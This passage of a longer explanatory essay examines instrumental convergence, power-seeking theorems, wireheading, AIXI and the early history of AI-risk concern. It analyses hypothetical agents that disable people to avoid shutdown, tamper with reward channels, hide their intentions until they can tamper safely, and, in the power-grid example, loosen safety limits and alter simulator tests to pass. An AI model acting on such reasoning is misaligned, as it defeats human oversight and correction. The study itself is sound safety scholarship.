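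### LeCun and Russell on fetching the coffee

Several leading researchers debated the second premise online in 2019, in a public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It began when Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, shared a short article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In it, they told readers not to fear the Terminator and argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans that drive and a survival instinct, they said, but a machine would have neither unless someone built it in.

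Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a small mathematical example, part of which the French site Parlons Futur reprints. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables that person. Suppose success is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so the best policy is to press it. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

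LeCun replied that the robot would lose its interest in surviving once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers could add more safeguards when they noticed bad behaviour. In the example, a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button would be enough, because pressing it would then be worth 0.98 and the robot would leave the person alone. Russell answered that adding a penalty changes the problem instead of solving it, since disabling the person is still the best policy in the original problem.

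Russell was right that an agent can have a reason to protect itself without any survival instinct, which refutes the article's central claim. LeCun was also right that the example shows little about machines whose designers foresaw the danger. But the penalty for pressing the button, like the one for recounting paperclips, applies only to an action that someone foresaw, and if the machine is powerful enough, its designers may not get a chance to correct an oversight. Russell prefers a machine that is unsure what people want and therefore has a reason to let them switch it off.

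Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, later criticised both sides in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun*. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy in a given environment. He and several colleagues had tried to answer that question mathematically.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what optimal policies have in common across many different reward functions. A reward function assigns a reward to every state of the environment, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible return.

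In a simple example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The outcome it reaches is permanent, and only that outcome's reward counts. If the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so accepting shutdown is best in one case out of four and staying on is best in three. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100. Staying on is usually better only because it offers more outcomes.

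Turner and colleagues' theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Roughly, if staying on opens up at least as many futures of the same shape as shutdown does, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour staying on as favour shutdown. Suppose that shutdown is worth 10 and that staying on leads to A, B or C, worth 5, 3 and 1. An agent with these rewards accepts shutdown. But of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four outcomes, 18 give the 10 to A, B or C, and in those cases the agent stays on.

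They also define power precisely:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best possible return from the state − reward of the state itself)

The average is over the reward functions under consideration, and γ is the discount factor. In the example with random rewards, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The state where the agent is still on and can choose has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could use it to help people.

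The phrase "tend to" in the title also has a technical meaning. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, optimal policies tend to take an action if that action is optimal for most reward functions. Counting goals this way gives the probability that a real system will resist shutdown only if each goal is about equally likely to end up in that system.

Developers who reward an agent for stopping when told are aiming for the six of the 24 arrangements that put the 10 on shutdown, so training does not pick goals at random. The developers may miss, but the number of other arrangements does not determine how often they will.

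Thorstad makes the same point with the example of a man who can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values helping her far above the rest. Three quarters of the ways of reassigning his values among these four options would make a crime his best option, yet nobody would conclude that he only narrowly escaped being a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that fraction without making him any more dangerous.

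In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move around in it forever but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying outside leads to only three outcomes, Dreamland is best in nine cases out of 12 by the earlier calculation. By the logic of the theorem, designers could prevent most agents from causing harm by giving them a big enough Dreamland. This reasoning and the argument about shutdown both assume that every state is a separate chance of a high reward. The natural reply, that a clever agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same and value them similarly, abandons that shared assumption.

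Even a proof that agents avoid shutdown would not establish that they will disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents which give enough weight to the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two extensions that try to bring the theorem closer to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency holds for a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives someone can change, not only for perfectly optimal agents. The second extension concerns the goals an agent might learn. Training rules out goals that would have led to poor scores, but it leaves many that fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that an agent with one of these remaining goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

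This is the most direct answer to the objection about random draws, but it doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still say how likely each remaining goal is. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. If he is right, a theorem about the best policy for each reward function may be little help in predicting what a trained agent will do.

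### Desires chosen at random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's goals are drawn at random. He imagines one called Sia and assigns a random strength of desire to every way the world could turn out. No outcome is favoured in advance, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants another. He then works out which choices she would probably make if she were perfectly rational.

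Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a single decision. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This is because a gamble over many outcomes averages good and bad ones, so she usually values it moderately, while a certain outcome may be one she wants very much. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

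Two more biases appear when one decision leads to another. In many simple cases Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, which supports part of Bostrom's list. She also favours choices that leave her more options later. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. Only one of the ten possible plans takes the prize on the first day, so there is a 90% chance that she will wait.

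Gallow shows that a bias towards options that can lead to more choices has little to do with survival, although it resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent called Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. She is likely to play, because roulette has more possible choices after it. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

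The analysis depends heavily on what Sia is allowed to want. Her desires may concern anything, including her own actions, so she might prefer calculating digits of pi to pausing to seize resources, even if the pause would let her calculate more digits in the end. A paperclip maximiser cares only about the number of paperclips, and developers often train agents to produce results. Gallow has shown that rationality alone does not lead agents to seek power, but Bostrom's case is stronger for the narrower group of agents that care only about results.

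### Objectives that score only results

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this narrower group of consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. In the paper's model, the designers prefer some outcomes to others but can describe their preferences only imperfectly, and the agent finds the policy that scores best on that description.

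To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. The first has an untrained neural network. It has learned nothing about the world or its designers' wishes, and it will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximises a randomly generated reward function. It understands the world very well, but its goal is unrelated to anyone's wishes, so it might rearrange the world beyond recognition. As in the paperclip story, the danger comes from the system's competence. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

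Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much the designers must tell the agent to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ D ÷ p

For each outcome, there is a chance that a highly capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Here p is the highest of these chances. D increases as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by p because, if any particular good outcome is probably out of reach, the designers must identify many others as fallbacks.

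How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose that the best possible result scores 1, anything below 0.5 is catastrophic, maximising an unrelated reward scores about 0.001, and p is one in a million. The designers would then need to supply about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the length of a novel. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and test results. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is proved, but these figures are rough guesses, and the conclusion that a safe objective is out of reach depends on them.

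The proof also assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent finds the best possible policy for that objective. The most questionable assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Human preferences are more orderly, since someone who learns that people dislike one kind of blackout can infer that they dislike most others. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but it still treats the groups as unrelated. Gallow makes a similar assumption about an agent's desires rather than the designers'.

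Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

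However, the paper also proves that, under mild conditions, an agent with an imperfect objective can do better than the harmless baseline if its designers limit how hard it optimises. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its pretrained version. Designers could also keep correcting the objective as the agent works, though the theorems do not cover this case.

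Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI companies produce. They acknowledge that companies usually stop training a system before releasing it, and that a released system with fixed weights is not explicitly maximising anything. They leave to future work whether such a system might still behave as if it were.

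## Machines that maximise reward and machines that maximise paperclips

Theorists connected the paperclip argument with reinforcement learning (RL) years before DeepMind's programs made RL look impressive. They worked with mathematical models of an ideal reinforcement learner, which tries to increase a signal it receives from the world, whereas a paperclip maximiser tries to change the world itself.

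Suppose a camera in a factory counts finished paperclips. One machine tries to increase the number of paperclips. Another receives the camera's count as its reward and tries to increase that reward. As long as neither can interfere with the camera, the two behave alike. Now suppose either machine could tape a photograph of a full warehouse over the lens. The first machine has no reason to do this, because the photograph adds no paperclips, but the second would get a high reward for almost no work.

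### AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner

Marcus Hutter described AIXI, his model of an ideal reinforcement learner, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* in December 2000, more than two years before the earliest known mention of the paperclip maximiser. He wanted to define the problem of AI precisely. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a program that drives a car, because nobody had stated exactly what driving well means.

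AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. Before each action, it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then takes the action that leads to the highest total reward, on average, across all of them. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give the full formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

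next action = the aₜ that achieves max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ρ (rho) is one candidate environment. Given the agent's actions, a, it assigns a probability to every sequence of inputs, x, where each input consists of an observation and a reward. The sequence includes everything the agent has already seen, so a candidate that made the past look unlikely has little influence. This is how AIXI learns.
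- K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so every extra bit halves the weight.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until m steps ahead.
- The alternating max and Σ signs stand for planning. The agent assumes that it will choose the best action at each step, and it averages over the inputs that might follow.

Suppose only two candidates still fit the past, and AIXI has one action left. In the simpler candidate, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the other, which takes three more bits to describe, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 5. The three-bit difference makes the simpler candidate eight times as likely, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The expected reward is 0.89 for the left lever and 0.56 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one. If the right lever gave 10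 in the second candidate, its expected reward would be 1.11, and AIXI would pull it instead.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, and many programs never finish running. Hutter also designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each one a time limit t. Its computing time is roughly proportional to t × 2^l. For programs of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Practical approximations consider far fewer environments and sample some possible futures, and one has learned to play simple games such as a version of Pac-Man.

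Hutter argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015 he and Jan Leike undermined that claim by showing that the relevant measure of optimality depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. This does not affect the safety argument, which applies to any agent that is very good at finding reward.

AIXI tries to increase only its reward. Hutter expected people to supply it, since "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But those people and the wires that carry the reward are part of the environment. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

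### When tampering pays

Researchers say a machine is wireheading when it seizes or alters the source of its reward. The term recalls a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats send an electric current into parts of their own brains, and the rats kept doing it.

A simple example shows when this is worthwhile. An agent earns 0.6 a step for honest work. It could instead spend 10 steps breaking into the computer that issues its reward, earning nothing in that time, and then receive the maximum of 1 at every step. Over T steps the totals are:

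honest work = 0.6T

tampering = T − 10

Honest work and tampering earn the same total reward when the agent plans T = 25 steps ahead. An agent that plans 20 steps ahead gets 12 from honest work and 10 from tampering, so it stays honest. One that plans 100 steps ahead gets 60 from honest work and 90 from tampering, so it tampers. If the agent plans without a time limit but discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, tampering wins when γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.6, or γ is above about 0.95. Giving more weight to later rewards is usually an advantage in RL, but here it makes tampering attractive.

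A paperclip maximiser in the same position would never tamper. If honest work produces six paperclips a step and tampering produces none, honest work is better over any period.

The example assumes that nobody intervenes. Suppose instead that people who catch the agent tampering switch it off for good, leaving it with nothing. Over a very long period, tampering is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a clever agent would therefore hide its intentions until it had gained enough power to tamper safely. In the meantime, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. The paper concludes that the mere possibility of future tampering gives an agent a strong motive for self-preservation and deception. The reasoning is sound for a patient agent with good prospects, but the conclusion is too sweeping,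 because the motive also depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how likely it is to succeed.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves. They gave agents modelled on AIXI access to a delusion box, an imaginary device that can change an agent's inputs just before the agent receives them. They argued for most of their results rather than formally proving them.

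The RL agent uses the box to set its reward to 1. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the existence of such a box, and honest work pays r on average if there is one. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. Using the box is better once

P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If r is 0.6, the agent uses the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists.

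Replacing the reward with a goal does not necessarily help. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations, so it can use the box to show itself the observations that count as success. A paperclip machine would have the same flaw if its programmers defined a paperclip as a certain pattern in a camera image. An agent that tries to predict its inputs sets the box to produce something easy to predict. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment leaves the box alone most of the time, because it can't learn anything new from the box.

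Ring and Orseau compare the RL agent's use of the box to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and still receives information about the world. These abilities matter in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite an agent's program. They analyse a case where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action and sets the box to show only zeros. The agent then receives full reward exactly as long as its program stays intact, so the best policy for getting reward is also the best policy for surviving. Ring and Orseau conclude that RL agents with such a box can, under reasonable conditions, behave just like agents whose only goal is to survive. The equivalence is exact only in their special case and for an agent that already knows its environment.

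The knowledge-seeking agent has been recommended as perhaps the best basis for a general AI. It behaves as its designers intended, but that does not make it safe. Knowledge is an open-ended goal that leaves out human welfare, and an agent seeking ever more of it could use any amount of energy and equipment for experiments.

### Agents that value outcomes

In the same year Daniel Dewey proposed replacing reward altogether. He argued that an RL agent's goal is always to get reward, which is not a human goal, so a very intelligent one would often work against people. His alternative was the value learner, an agent that is unsure which utility function is the right one and learns about it from experience. (A utility function gives every possible course of events a score.) The agent chooses actions by this rule:

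value of an action = sum over possible histories of (probability of the history, given the action × average score of that history)

A history is everything the agent does and observes. The average weights each possible utility function by how likely it is given that history.

*value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that must deliver a sandwich either to someone's home or to their workplace. Suppose each place is equally likely to be right, a correct delivery is worth 1, and checking the person's location first subtracts 0.1. Guessing is then worth 0.5 on average and checking first is worth 0.9, so the drone has a reason to find out what the person wants.

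It also has little reason to forge the answer. If the drone sends itself a fake message saying that the person is at home, the forgery is part of its history, and a sensible rule for weighing evidence would give the message no weight. Under Dewey's proposal, designers don't have to write down human values, but they do have to supply this rule by stating exactly what counts as evidence about those values. A mistake in the rule could bring wireheading back.

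Others tried to make the agent judge its plans by the state of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment, not directly from its inputs. A person who cares about their health and relationships has a reason to refuse a wire in the brain, and such an agent would refuse tampering for a similar reason. One objection is that the agent then needs an accurate model of the world. The paper replies that an agent with a bad model, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has simpler problems than wireheading.

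*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a more direct fix, in which the agent judges future events by its current reward function, even if it could install a different one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives an example. An agent reads its reward function from an input terminal, and the current function gives a reward of 1 for each new paperclip. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or install a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens. An ordinary reward maximiser would install the new function even if it had to fight people for the terminal and had only a 1% chance of winning, because the expected reward would still be 10^9998. An agent that judges both actions by the current function scores making the paperclips at 10 and installing the new function at 0, so it makes the paperclips.

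The repair stops the agent from tampering, but it does so by making the agent much more like a paperclip maximiser. According to Bostrom's 2003 argument, such an agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its reward function, even though the terminal was there to let them correct it. The repair also leaves the inputs unprotected. If the current function counts paperclips in a camera image, a photograph of paperclips can still raise the count.

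### Seizing control to protect a reward

In a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the most detailed case that a reward maximiser would be dangerous. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* using an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to an RL agent as its reward. Cohen assumes the number is always right, so the argument does not depend on a badly chosen measure.

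From what it has seen, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, so the agent concludes that only the camera's input matters. Its best plan is then to control that input and prevent anyone from ever interfering with it.

The argument needs six assumptions:

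1. The agent can think of possible sources of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not start out overwhelmingly biased towards the explanation that its designers intended.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake.
5. The agent can act in enough different ways that some plan for taking control would probably work.
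6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

An agent that seeks only to maximise its own reward could still endanger people. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues expect such an agent to keep using energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress" around its sensors, even to guard against threats as unlikely as a comet strike. In Cohen's example, reducing the chance of failing to secure permanent maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million would justify any such effort. People need some of the same energy to grow food. In an essay republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

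Cohen argues that an agent taking the shortcut of overwriting the reward in its own memory would also have to secure the computer, because otherwise people would notice and switch it off the next day. He doubts that a weaker agent would attempt a smaller version of the plan, since anything that looked bad would lead to a shutdown. If he is right, good behaviour from weak agents is little evidence that strong ones will behave well.

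Cohen accepts that some of the assumptions can fail. A chess program would probably never consider that its reward comes from a computer on Earth, because winning at chess is a much simpler explanation. A short-sighted agent that cares only about its next five rewards would lose too much reward by experimenting, and the agent in the earlier example would not tamper either, because it would need more than 25 steps to benefit. Cohen had also deliberately designed an agent to break the assumption about rational planning. Designers can therefore avoid the conclusion, but the resulting agent may be less useful for long and varied tasks.

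The assumption about the agent's initial bias is probably the weakest. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested showing the agent during training that paper in front of the camera does not count. Cohen imagined doing this with a button that marks such rewards as false. He replied that the agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. That explanation fits the new data but is more complicated, and enough such lessons might make it too complicated for the agent to consider. Cohen thought this was worth investigating. The question can't be settled by reasoning alone, because the answer depends on which explanations are simple for a particular learning system.

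Other AIs might also obstruct the agent. Cohen thinks they would be poor guards, because an agent that wants reward would do nothing if offered maximum reward forever. If designers rewarded one agent for defeating another, he would expect the balance to last only until one gained an advantage. His argument holds if the guards are also far-sighted reward maximisers, but people could use guards of a different kind. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects to the whole argument on the grounds that training with reward does not produce agents that seek reward.

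### Whether a wireheading machine is safer

Some early writers on AI risk did not have reward maximisers in mind. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets RL agents aside in a footnote because they might wirehead and might never become superintelligent. It argues that such an agent does not model itself, so it cannot protect or improve its own hardware. This is a fair description of AIXI, whose calculations take place outside the world it acts on, but not of RL agents in general, since one that learns enough about computers could learn that it runs on one.

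A better reason for thinking a wireheading machine safer is that its designers can cap its reward. If honest work earns a reward of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, and a failed attempt at tampering means permanent shutdown, a patient agent gains by tampering only if its chance of success is above about 95%. The agent that would fight people for its terminal with a 1% chance of success would do so only because its reward has no cap. A paperclip maximiser would also accept far worse odds than 95%, because a conquered galaxy could hold vastly more paperclips than any factory will make. Designers could therefore make a reward-maximising agent somewhat safer by capping its reward and rewarding honest work at close to the maximum.

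Giving the agent high rewards stops working when it is almost certain to win. A penalty for effort or harm might restrain a machine that endlessly recounts its paperclips, but it could not restrain a successful wireheader, because an agent that controls its reward can remove a penalty that is part of that reward. Designers would have to build the limit into how the agent chooses actions, for example by giving it a short planning horizon.

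A wireheading machine is therefore likely to be safer than a paperclip maximiser while people still have a good chance of stopping it. Once a far-sighted wireheading machine can overpower people, it is dangerous for much the same reasons as a paperclip maximiser. It has to keep running, people might switch it off, and extra resources make its position more secure.

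## When concern rose and what explains it

Shane Legg studied ideal reinforcement learners and later helped build real ones. He began a doctorate under Marcus Hutter in 2003 and wrote a thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Before DeepMind built its reinforcement learning (RL) agents, Legg already feared that such a machine could end in disaster.

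### DeepMind's founders and the sale to Google

In October 2009 Legg ended a talk in London with a slide called the Halloween Scenario. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, lists its assumptions about the early 2020s. Desktop computers would perform a million billion calculations a second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then build brain-like AI, and the most promising groups would get to run theirs on supercomputers a thousand times faster. Legg expected that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make the result safe.

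RL was therefore part of why Legg was alarmed four years before DeepMind's Atari-playing program. In Wood's account, though, Legg presented RL as one of three ingredients that would bring powerful AI sooner, not as what would make it dangerous.

He was blunter in a 2011 interview, in which he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He said one warning sign that human-level AI was getting close would be a machine that could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw input and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari player met the first condition two years later but not the second, because it needed a new network for each game.

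Legg had explained in 2009 why he would try to build the machine despite these fears, when he criticised Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. As he understood it, MIRI thought that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could be safe. Legg thought that betting everything on such a constrained approach would almost certainly fail. He preferred to back several teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and make the leading design as safe as possible once it started to work.

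DeepMind also looked for money among people who took AI risk seriously. Hassabis first showed the company's name in public at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI that MIRI had helped to start. *DeepMind and Google* reports that he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that his real aim was a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later funded much research on AI risk.

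Few researchers shared the founders' worry at first. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with Patel, Legg said that DeepMind had always had a safety group but struggled to fill it. Its first hire, in about 2013, had already published on AI safety but would only take the job part-time, because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Legg also used to raise the risks of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. He told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

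Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Tallinn, who had not taken part in the negotiations, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially and DeepMind chose it partly because of the board. The public response was about a more familiar concern, mass unemployment. The Oxford Martin School reported a warning about it from Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI risk at Oxford and welcomed the board.

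The board is better evidence of what DeepMind's founders feared than of real oversight. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board had met and was still educating its members. A year later the company would not tell The Guardian who the members were. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on AI's effects on society. Legassick and Harding (2017) introduced it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, writing that technology is not value neutral. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that the unit was not the promised board.

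Hassabis connected the board with DeepMind's game-playing agents, but mainly to say how far the company still had to go. In an interview that 9to5Google quotes, he said, "We're still playing Atari games currently," and added that the company was on the first rungs of the ladder.

### A book, two famous names and a meeting in Puerto Rico

AI risk became a newspaper subject in 2014. On 1 May, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, warned in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They cited self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the voice assistants on phones as signs of rapid progress. They did not mention DeepMind's agents, although Google had bought the company three months earlier.

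Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. In August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. He was answering a question about his new speech software, which learned to predict his next word.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the charity the year before. Thousands of people, including DeepMind's founders, then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter's list of recent successes included speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, but no game-playing agent. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July it awarded about $7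 million to 37 research projects. This was little compared with what companies were spending on AI, but it meant that academics could now get grants for work on AI safety.

### OpenAI's founders and their rivals

The founding of OpenAI is a better test of motives, because a lawsuit and the company's own publications have made its founders' private messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins in May 2015, when Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In the published emails from that year, the two men wrote about Google, DeepMind and who would control the technology, and neither mentioned RL.

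Musk had also fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. According to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis had hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers in a single team. He invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, where they heard the company's plans. The meeting helped to create a competitor, OpenAI, and Hassabis was angry when it appeared.

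OpenAI opened in December 2015, a month before DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional player. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was obviously making major progress. The reason he gave was what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", though he may well have been thinking of AlphaGo too. In April, six weeks after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, a journalist asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fears about AI hysterical. Musk's example of AI going wrong was a Microsoft chatbot that had recently turned abusive.

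RL appears in the emails as a path to AGI only in 2017. OpenAI was already training a program to play the video game Dota 2 against copies of itself. In June, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, described such self-play as a key path to AGI. He argued that an agent's opponents improve as it does, so it always faces a challenge of the right difficulty and has to become more intelligent "without bound". In January 2018, Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that Dota and AlphaGo had validated this path. He warned that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety in broad terms within three years.

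The founders' fears were still largely about people. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but they now worried that the company structure under discussion would let Musk do the same. An AI dictatorship requires a machine that obeys its owner, which a paperclip maximiser would not do. Both fears made it urgent to get ahead of DeepMind, but only the fear of a paperclip maximiser depends on what RL does to a machine's goals.

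### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the rise in concern is that learning agents gave an old argument visible examples. After the Atari player and AlphaGo, it was harder for sceptics to say, as they could before 2013, that computers do what their programmers tell them and have no goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that theorists today argue that more agentic systems are likely to have goals in tension with human flourishing, and illustrate this with cases in which RL agents exploited a badly chosen reward or learned the wrong goal. Videos of these agents can persuade engineers who would never read philosophy papers.

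Another view is that concern rose because of publicity. The arguments had circulated for a decade on mailing lists and in conference papers with few readers. Bostrom collected them in a book from a respected university press, and Musk and Hawking brought them to millions of people. The timing fits this view well, since Musk named the book when he warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, within weeks of its publication.

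Sociologists and critics of the field explain the rise in concern by how its supporters organised. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) call AI safety an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It began to form in the early 2000s and grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, add that its members' funding sources overlap. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the ideas further back, to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future should be a priority). If these writers are right, concern rose because a committed group recruited people and paid for research. Much of the record above supports this. Tallinn, for example, invested in DeepMind and helped found the charity behind the Puerto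 Rico meeting.

Concern may instead have risen because AI in general was getting better. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and speech recognition and translation soon improved too. People have more reason to worry about powerful AI if they think it is decades away rather than centuries, whatever method produces it. This would explain why Hawking and his co-authors wrote about cars and voice assistants, and why the Puerto Rico letter left out games.

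### What came first

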